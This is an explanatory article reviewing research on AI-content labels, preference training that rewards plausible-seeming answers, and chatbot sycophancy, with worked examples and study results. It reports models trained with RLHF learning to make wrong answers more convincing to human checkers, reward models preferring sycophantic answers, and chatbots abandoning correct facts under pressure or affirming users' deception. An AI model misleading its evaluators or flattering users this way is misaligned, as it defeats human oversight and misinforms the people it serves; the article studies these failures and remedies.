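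The two studies may be consistent with each other. Gallegos and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of three points out of 100 in policy support, and Altay and Gilardi found effects on perceived accuracy of only about two to four percentage points. In the Gallegos study, the AI label could still have reduced persuasion by up to 1.7 points compared with no label, or about a sixth of the total effect.

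The label's effect also depends on what people think it means. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some participants that AI had only polished a journalist's article or written a first draft from a journalist's sources. For these participants, the label had no significant effect on ratings. When others were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered ratings about as much as it did without an explanation. People apparently assume that "AI-generated" means no journalist was involved.

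Other research is also mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people thought less of a source's competence once they knew it was AI, but rated its advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. In another, people found arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. Akpinar and colleagues cite 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann in which people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed that they had used AI.

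### Why distrust of AI text does not improve discernment

A label that lowers belief in true and false headlines by the same amount changes response bias but not discernment. It can help only if it is more common on false claims than on true ones, as Bayes' theorem shows:

$$\frac{p(\text{true}\mid\text{label})}{p(\text{false}\mid\text{label})} = \frac{p(\text{true})}{p(\text{false})} \times \frac{p(\text{label}\mid\text{true})}{p(\text{label}\mid\text{false})}$$

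Suppose that readers accept 70% of true claims and 50% of false ones, and that an AI label lowers both figures by 10 points.

| Share of true claims with the label | Share of false claims with the label | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 65% | 45% | 20 points |
| 30% | 60% | 67% | 44% | 23 points |
| 60% | 30% | 64% | 47% | 17 points |

The first row corresponds to the headline experiments, in which true and false headlines were equally likely to carry the label. In the second, AI text is less reliable than other text, so distrusting it helps readers tell true claims from false ones. In the third, AI text is more reliable, so the same distrust makes readers worse at telling them apart.

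In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the gap was wider with an AI label, but this may reflect the difference in topics. A label also cannot help someone choose between answers from a single chatbot, because AI wrote all of them.

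## How training can reward answers that seem right

Developers who train a chatbot want to reward accurate answers, but the people who rate the answers, like the chatbot's readers, often can't tell which ones are accurate.

### What the score measures

In preference training, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model, which imitates people's ratings, scores each one. A program then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats.

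In a common method called GRPO, the direction and size of each adjustment depend on the answer's "advantage":

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Accuracy affects the advantage only through the score. Suppose the model writes four false answers, and a rater approves the most convincing one (a score of 1) and rejects the others (0). The approved answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training makes the model more likely to give the approved answer even though it is false.

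The score measures how good an answer seems to the rater, so it reflects accuracy only as far as the rater can detect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a model's answers are true, and that raters approve 80% of the true answers and 30% of the false ones. They then approve 60% of all answers (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3). If polish raises approval of the false answers to 70%, overall approval rises to 76% with no gain in accuracy, and the share of approved answers that are false rises from 20% to 37%.

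Without polish, the model would have to raise its accuracy from 60% to 92% to get the same approval that polish brings. Polish also weakens the incentive to be right. Replacing a false answer with a true one raises the chance of approval by 50 percentage points if the false answer is plain, but by only 10 if it is polished.

### What preference data reward

Raters can see whether an answer agrees with the user without checking any facts. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested whether raters reward agreement, using 15,000 pairs of answers in which people had marked the one they preferred. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the features that best predicted people's choices, though not always the best. More truthful answers were also more likely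 to be preferred. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

The researchers also tested 266 common misconceptions on the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. An answer that argued for the user's misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each false answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score on a similar reward model.

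In another test, a model was told to write 4,096 sycophantic answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and the answer that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest was kept. About 75% of the kept answers were sycophantic. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25%, so truthful answers were often available but did not get the top score. Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy, however. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, and during it some forms of sycophancy increased while others decreased.

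More recent work suggests that raters prefer agreement less strongly and less uniformly than this implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human preferences: HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues used; Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, with raters from five countries. A model graded how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it. The gap in the table is the share of cases in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

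| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

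Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right, so agreeing was accurate. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could still learn to agree too broadly from data in which the user is usually right. They did not train a model on these preferences, so they could not test this.

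Developers also use language models as judges that follow written instructions on what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They had another model write the instructions, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

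A small model trained with these judges agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, but it averaged only three percentage points, even though the researchers had looked for values that would produce it. Values chosen at random had mixed effects.

Model judges can also miss faults in reasoning. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, asked four small models whether the answer to a maths problem followed from the worked solution. They passed between 78% and 99% of solutions with a necessary step deleted. That is partly defensible, since a reader can often fill in the missing step. Failing to catch invented facts is harder to excuse. The largest model flagged only 29% of solutions that contained one, compared with 2% of intact solutions.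 If such a judge supplied the reward in training, it would usually fail to penalize an invented fact.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

The approval example assumes that a model can learn to polish its false answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary preference training, without any instruction to deceive. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual technical name for such training.)

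In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with either a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes or one based on people's judgments of similar arguments. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and the reward depended on whether the program passed two simple tests. The researchers had found that people checking programs mostly relied on such tests.

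The researchers then hired people to judge answers from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
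|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers approved, before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved, after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |
| All judgments that were mistaken, before | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| All judgments that were mistaken, after | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, readers did worse than chance.

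For the questions, the trained model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which gave the error away. The programs, by contrast, became harder to read, with more tangled logic, so the students relied on their own short tests, which the wrong programs often passed. Preference training can therefore favour whatever gets an error past the people checking, even if it makes the answer harder to read.

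The three-minute limit probably made the effect larger, since the passages take about 15 minutes to read in full. But Wen and colleagues note that the people who supply real preference data may spend only a minute on an answer. Their models were also far smaller than today's chatbots, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens now.

People still have trouble judging later models' answers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had people evaluate several chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance or consistency, and relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. The study did not compare models before and after preference training, so it can't show that training caused the problem.

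### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

Developers can avoid raters' mistakes by scoring answers automatically against a known solution, but the usual scoring method also rewards some plausible falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score.

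Suppose a model knows 50 of the answers on a 100-question test and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it scores 60 on average and gives 40 false answers. If it admits it doesn't know, it scores 50 and gives no false answers. A developer who picks the higher-scoring model will pick the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

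They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering, which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 50%, each mistake costs one point. The guessing model would then score 20 and the honest one 50.

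Some errors arise even before post-training. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn one only from text that mentions it. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Post-training removes some other errors, such as common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues also argue that tests create an incentive to guess, but they do not measure how much of any model's guessing comes from that incentive.

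### Whether plausibility has replaced evaluation

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a much broader argument in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They use "epistemia" for a condition in which linguistic plausibility replaces evaluation, so people feel they know something without having judged it. Their argument combines a claim about users with a claim that language models can't evaluate anything, and the evidence for the claim about users is better.

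A search engine returns several documents for the user to compare, while a chatbot gives one finished answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that people take the answer's fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy and skip the comparison. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues support a moderate version of this claim. Readers trusted answers more when they sounded more confident, and rated correct answers only slightly higher than incorrect ones.

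But the people in Wen and colleagues' experiment tried to judge the answers and failed. They used the full three minutes on each question, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the untrained one. Telling such people not to trust fluent text would probably help less than giving them more time or better tools.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate, because the harm lies in bypassing judgment. By that standard, looking up a date in a good encyclopedia would be harmful too. They could reply that an encyclopedia's editors checked the date, but their argument would then depend largely on their claim that nothing in a language model does such checking.

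According to that claim, a model distinguishes text only by how likely it is, not by whether it is true. On this view, it has no internal signal of uncertainty, so "I'm not sure" is just another likely phrase. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call epistemia "architectural" and conclude that larger or more accurate models won't remove it. *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi's Scientific American article for a general audience, instead calls it a flaw in how people interpret models. People could learn to correct such a flaw.

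Recent experiments indicate that models have an internal signal of uncertainty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first requiring an answer and then allowing the models to decline. The models mostly declined the questions on which their confidence had been low.

To test whether confidence affects how often a model declines to answer, the researchers measured the average difference between one model's internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions made it decline less often, and subtracting it made it decline more often. There would be no reason to expect this result if the model's expressions of doubt were only likely phrases.

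This ability has clear limits. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran (2026) asked 20 leading models whether they could answer questions from six tests. Their confidence stopped tracking their performance once he removed the questions on which all the models gave the same judgment. A model's stated confidence may therefore reflect how hard a question is for models in general more than what that particular model can do. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) also finds that models can partly assess their own answers, but with substantial gaps, and are usually overconfident.

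Quattrociocchi and colleagues also overlook training on checkable answers when they write as if models learn only to produce likely text. A model rewarded for solving maths problems learns to produce correct solutions, whether or not they sound good. In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. It also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a proof that only sounded right would fail.

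The models found the proof the day before the Lean version existed, so they reached a correct argument without Lean checking it for them. Plausible arguments for a famous open problem are easy to write and nearly always wrong. A system that could not tell good steps from bad ones would have had almost no chance of finding a valid proof.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about users but think the comparison with people is unfair, because it sets a person with instruments, colleagues and institutions against a model without its search tools, its users or anyone who checks its work. They note that a telescope does not see as an astronomer does but still contributes to knowledge, because people control how they use it and test the results. On this view, a model should be judged by whether it, its tools and the people around it together catch errors. For the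 conjecture, the checks include Lean and the mathematicians who confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Someone who asks a chatbot about leg pain usually has no comparable checks.

### Rewarding something other than approval

Wen and colleagues also trained models in the same setting but rewarded them for correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, and that rewarding correctness can fix it where answers can be checked.

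Problems whose answers can be checked automatically are found mainly in mathematics and programming. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model on such problems, using automatic checks instead of a learned reward model. The model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Developers can also write examples with known answers to teach a particular lesson. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes training on examples in which the truth of a statement did not depend on the user's opinion. Afterwards, the larger models no longer agreed with users who endorsed clearly wrong sums.

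A reward for correct answers alone still encourages guessing. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues had models state their confidence $q$ along with each answer and used the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states exactly $p$, and it is then $p^2$. The model therefore gains both from being right and from being honest about its chances. Damani and colleagues found that stated confidence matched accuracy much better, with no loss of accuracy.

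Another approach is to train models to write answers that are easy to verify. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2024 with primary-school maths problems. They trained a small model to recognise correct solutions, and a larger model to alternate between writing correct solutions and writing wrong ones. In both roles, the larger model earned rewards when the small model accepted its solutions. Each round gave the small model harder errors to learn from.

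As training went on, people with little time became better at checking the solutions that the larger model wrote in its honest role. When training rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became harder to follow. However, the model trained to write solutions that were easy to check solved fewer problems than the one trained only to be correct.

For questions whose answers can't be checked automatically, researchers have proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. They hope that exposing a false argument is easier than defending it. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with the same set of passages and questions that Wen and colleagues used, but did not let the judges read the passages. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made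 the judges more accurate, presumably because each debater had an opponent that could point out its errors.

Some of this benefit comes from hearing someone who has read the passage. To account for this, a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues compared human debates to arguments from a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after hearing the single expert.

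Debate helps less when the judge can already see all the relevant material. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it in 2024 on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned a side at random. But compared with judges answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not, and the results on other tasks, such as mathematics, were mixed.

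## Models that agree with the user

Preference training can encourage sycophancy, which takes several forms. A model can echo the user's opinion, drop a correct answer when the user objects, praise work because the user wrote it, or accept a false assumption in a question. For example, antibiotics don't cure colds, but a user who asks why they do may get an explanation.

### How common each form is

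*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured all four forms in GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model given no special instructions.

| Form | What the model did | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Echoing opinions | Chose the one of two answers that matched the user's stated view | 72% to 80% |
| Dropping correct answers | Ended with a wrong answer after the user repeatedly argued against the right one | 40% |
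| Praising work | Gave warmer feedback when the user said they really liked the work | 95% |
| Accepting a framing | Took on the user's assumptions without questioning them | 50% |

These rates need different baselines. A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50% on the tests of opinions and praise. The 40% includes questions the model would have got wrong anyway, and some of the assumptions it accepted were probably reasonable.

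The result for praise is the most lopsided. Naveed and Fain had the model comment on poems, arguments and mathematical work, and another model compared the comments. When the user said they really disliked a piece, the feedback was warmer than usual in only 2% of comparisons. Users who say what they think of a piece therefore mostly get feedback that agrees with them.

Models drop correct answers more often when the user pushes harder. Even a version of GPT-5.4-mini instructed to put agreement before accuracy switched to a wrong answer only 15% of the time when the user questioned its answer once. Repeated argument had a much larger effect.

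In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a report on what AI models tell people about climate change. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and invented evidence. Every model gave way on some answers, and some models endorsed falsehoods, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure, according to Das's *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (2026).

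About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. A model that starts at 92% accuracy and loses 33 points gives up about 36% of its correct answers in all, and about 29% at the first objection. That is less than the eight in ten of all answers that one of the report's authors seemed to suggest in an interview, but it is still a lot, because the first objection contained no evidence.

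The University of Arizona's *Study* (2026), a news release, describes tests of seven models in long conversations that contained repeated false statements. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the falsehoods and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely. All seven were more susceptible on obscure topics, where users are also least able to notice a mistake. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so the user's final answer depended on when they stopped asking. The models are all old by now, so the study is more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for estimating current rates.

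Four of the seven models corrected all their errors when given a second chance. Changing an answer is a fault only if the answer was right, and a model that always backed down would also correct many of its errors. The climate researchers challenged only correct answers, so their test can't distinguish a model that always gives in from one that reconsiders too readily but usually settles on the right answer. A complete test would challenge both right and wrong answers and measure how well the model discerns which ones to change, just as a test of human readers needs both true and false claims.

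A false assumption can be harder for a model to resist than an open challenge, because the user does not ask whether the assumption is true. In a study that one of the researchers described in Stuff (2026), models produced true and false statements about films and books, then checked them in a separate conversation. The researchers then casually mentioned the false ones as scenes they loved. Models sometimes went along with a scene they had already identified as false. According to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, the models often added accurate historical details about Hitler to nonexistent film scenes, which made the scenes more believable.

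Training a chatbot to sound friendlier may also make it more sycophantic, even if the developer doesn't intend that. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (University of Oxford, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions made more factual errors than the originals and agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models giving personal advice affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when the user described deception or illegal behaviour. This figure is relative, so if people had approved of 40% of the actions, for example, the models would have approved of about 60%.

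### How agreement can make people surer without making them right

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that sycophancy can mislead people who don't want flattery and who reason correctly from what they see. In their model, a user starts with some evidence, forms a hypothesis and mentions it to a chatbot. An honest chatbot replies with evidence drawn from the actual world. A sycophantic chatbot replies with evidence one would expect if the hypothesis were true. The user does not know this and treats the reply as independent evidence.

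Suppose that each message either supports or opposes a hypothesis H. If H is true, an honest chatbot sends supporting messages 80% of the time, and if H is false it sends them 20% of the time. A supporting message then multiplies the user's odds on H by four, and an opposing one divides them by four. In log-odds, each message moves the user up or down by log 4, or about 1.39. A sycophantic chatbot sends supporting messages 80% of the time in either case, so the average change per message is

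$$0.8 \times \log 4 - 0.2 \times \log 4 \approx 0.83$$

Five messages add about 4.16 to the log-odds, which turns even odds into 64 to 1. A user who began at 50% is now about 98% sure of H. Counting the messages gives the same result, because four in favour and one against leave a net three in favour, each of which multiplies the odds by four.

| | Belief after five typical messages from an honest chatbot | Belief after five typical messages from a sycophantic chatbot |
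|---|---|---|
| H is true | 98% | 98% |
| H is false | 2% | 98% |

The sequence of messages will vary by chance. About 74% of users will see at least four supporting messages and end up at 98% or higher, and another 20% will see three and end up at 80%. The remaining 6% will see mostly opposing messages and come to doubt H. These percentages are the same whether or not H is true.

Although individual users become surer, Batista and Griffiths prove that average belief across users does not move. Write $d_0$ for the initial evidence, $h^*$ for the hypothesis a user mentions and $d_1$ for the chatbot's reply. The average belief in any hypothesis $h$ after the reply is

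$$\sum_{d_1} \frac{p(d_1\mid h)\,p(h\mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1\mid h')\,p(h'\mid d_0)} \;\sum_{h^*} p(d_1\mid h^*)\,p(h^*\mid d_0) \;=\; p(h\mid d_0)$$

The fraction is Bayes' theorem. Its denominator equals the sum after it, which is the chance of receiving each reply, so the two cancel and leave the belief that users started with. In the example, half of the users who start at 50% would mention H and half would mention its opposite. Most of the first group would become nearly certain of H and most of the second nearly certain that it was false, so the average would stay at 50%.

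The proof assumes that users mention each hypothesis in proportion to how likely they think it is. Of 100 people who think H is 60% likely, 60 would mention H and 40 would mention the alternative. But people may instead mention whichever hypothesis they think is more likely. All 100 would then mention H, and a single message from the sycophantic chatbot would raise their average belief from 60% to 74%. In that case, a chatbot that agreed with everyone would strengthen whichever view was already more common.

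### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their analysis with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and must work out the rule behind them. Many guess something like "even numbers that go up by two" and then test it on a sequence such as 8-10-12, which fits their guess but also broader rules. In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even.

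The researchers recruited 557 people to solve the puzzle with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, people saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. The chatbot chose the second and third sequences, and its instructions differed between groups.

| Chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
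| Showed even numbers that broke the person's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the person's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% | – |
| Showed even numbers that fitted the person's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no instructions beyond running the game | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary model found the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random examples, and they became slightly more confident in their answers. The discovery rates differed by 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0).

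The other comparisons provide weaker evidence. The most direct test of whether confirming examples hinder discovery compares them with disconfirming ones, and the difference in discovery rates (8.4% against 14.1%) was not significant (p = 0.143). The ordinary model did significantly worse than the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043).

Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the ordinary model was equivalent to the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. The two groups did not differ significantly in discovery (p = 0.686) or confidence (p = 0.159). But in testing for equivalence, they treated any difference in discovery of up to 11.9 percentage points as negligible, and that margin is twice the ordinary model's success rate.

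Dropout also differed between the groups. Final confidence ratings were missing for 16.1% of people in the random group and only 1.8% in the confirming group, perhaps because people gave up when the numbers made no sense. This could bias the comparison of confidence in either direction, but it is unlikely to explain the gap in how often the two groups found the rule. Even if 16% of the random group had left before giving a final answer, and none of them would have found the rule, the group's success rate would still be about 25%.

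Sycophancy is a less certain explanation for the ordinary model's results. A model that sees 2-4-6 may offer 8-10-12 because it continues the pattern, whatever the user has guessed. Batista and Griffiths leave out this possibility, since all the explanations they suggest involve the model responding to what the user believes. The flattering chatbot, which was instructed to make people feel clever, had twice the success rate of the ordinary one, though they don't report a test of that difference. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than praise. To avoid the problem, a user could ask for cases that would prove their guess wrong, or ask without mentioning the guess.

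### Users who expect agreement

The analysis assumes that users take the chatbot for an unbiased source, but many people know that chatbots flatter. Whether this protects them depends on how sure they are. Suppose the user in the earlier example thinks there is a chance $q$ that the chatbot is sycophantic and a chance $1-q$ that it is honest. After four supporting messages and one opposing message, the odds on H are

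$$\frac{64}{(1-q) + 64q}$$

If $q$ is zero, the odds are 64 to 1, as before. If $q$ is one, they stay even, because the user knows the messages would have been the same whatever the truth.

| User's estimate of the chance that the chatbot is sycophantic | Belief in H after the five messages |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% |

If a chatbot is sycophantic, a user who thinks there is a 10% chance of that still ends up 90% sure of something they have no evidence for. Vaguely knowing that chatbots can flatter is therefore weak protection, though it does limit the error. If the user assigns sycophancy a probability of $q$, their odds can never exceed $1/q$, however many messages arrive. Someone who thinks sycophancy is as likely as honesty can never be more than 67% sure.

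Complete certainty protects the user but makes the chatbot useless, because in this example its messages contain no information about H. Real answers usually contain some. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) model a chatbot whose answers depend on both the facts and the user's view. Users who know how much it leans towards their view can correct for this and recover the information.

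Suppose 70% of a chatbot's arguments favour the user's plan when the plan is good and 54% when it is bad. The chatbot takes the user's side either way, but a user familiar with this pattern can recognise weaker support as a warning. A newcomer may see that most of the arguments are in favour and go ahead. In this model, sycophancy distorts decisions only when there is more of it than users expect.

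### Effects on decisions and beliefs

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether AI advice pushes people further in the direction they were already leaning. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest in stocks, or what tax someone owes. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone, talked for about three minutes to a chatbot set up to resemble ordinary consumer products, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

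The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument if it suited the user. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. At a lenient threshold (p < 0.10), their choices moved closer together in 10 of the 30 tasks and further apart in one. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected AI advice to drive people apart.

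The chatbot brought people's choices closer together and, in the tasks with a correct answer, improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Convergence is not always an improvement, since a person's first leaning may be right. Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts or gave a larger share of opposing arguments, but convergence was unrelated to how long people chatted. This suggests that people learned from the chatbot rather than just benefiting from extra time to think.

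The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that suited the user, and people's choices converged less after talking to it. But their choices were not significantly further apart than those of people who had no chatbot (p = 0.34). People who used AI less than weekly also converged less, which fits the idea that experienced users correct for flattery.

Experiments by Cheng and colleagues, with 2,405 people, found more harm. A single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to repair a conflict with another person and more convinced that they were in the right. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more. A chatbot usually has only the user's account of a quarrel, so it has few facts with which to correct them, whereas in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks it had the whole problem.

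A model that agrees with users can contradict itself. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair telling the same conflict from opposite perspectives. In 25% of the pairs, the model told both parties that they were not at fault. Both verdicts could be correct in a few cases, but two people who consult the chatbot separately will each find support for their side.

Steve Rathje and colleagues studied political conversations in 2025. According to Batista and Griffiths, they found that brief conversations with sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard models had no effect on attitudes. Attitudes shifted only when models were explicitly instructed to agree or disagree, and only in some cases.

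In a longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,364 people discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. Certainty stayed flat or declined slightly over that time. People with the sycophantic AI were more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but no more certain than people with the neutral one. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations, so the study cannot rule out that certainty grows when a model keeps building on the same idea.

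People felt better understood by the sycophantic AI and said they were more likely to act on its advice. They also became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 with the neutral AI.

### The gap between accuracy and approval

A short instruction can make a model much less sycophantic. Naveed and Fain told one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first, remain respectful, disagree when appropriate, and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. After a user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, this "objective" assistant was still right on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model. The two did about equally well on questions where nobody applied pressure (53.0% and 54.3%), so the instruction changed how the model handled pressure but had little effect on its knowledge.

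To see how people would react, the researchers had 200 participants discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four assistants. These were the ordinary and objective assistants, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one.

| | Objective | Ordinary | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
| Discussions in which the person's opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 38.9% |
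| Discussions in which the person became less confident | 13.9% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

The objective assistant performed better under pressure, but people found it less satisfying than the ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41 on a five-point scale) and trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26). They also rated it the least respectful of the assistants.

The study tested accuracy with factual questions but collected ratings from conversations about opinions, so no participant marked the objective assistant down for defending a correct fact against them. The instructions also changed the assistant's manner, not just its readiness to agree, so people may have disliked how it disagreed. If so, developers could close much of the gap by making the model more tactful. The problem is harder if people dislike even tactful disagreement.

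The assistants did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions (p = 0.671), but with about 50 people per assistant, the study could have missed moderate differences. This measure also doesn't distinguish a change of mind from a shift towards a more extreme view. People who talked to the objective assistant had about five times the odds of losing confidence as people who talked to the ordinary one, but the overall test of this outcome fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.056). On contested policies with no right answer, it is also unclear whether lower confidence is an improvement.

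In a separate study, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails they had written. Those with the objective assistant added more words to their drafts, but the final emails were about equally good in all groups. So the objective assistant got lower ratings even though its help was no worse, at least for a short and fairly easy task.

Making a chatbot more sycophantic than usual does not seem to make people like it much more. In Naveed and Fain's study, people rated the sycophantic assistants no higher than the ordinary one. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that existing models may already flatter users about as much as users want. They also compared 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

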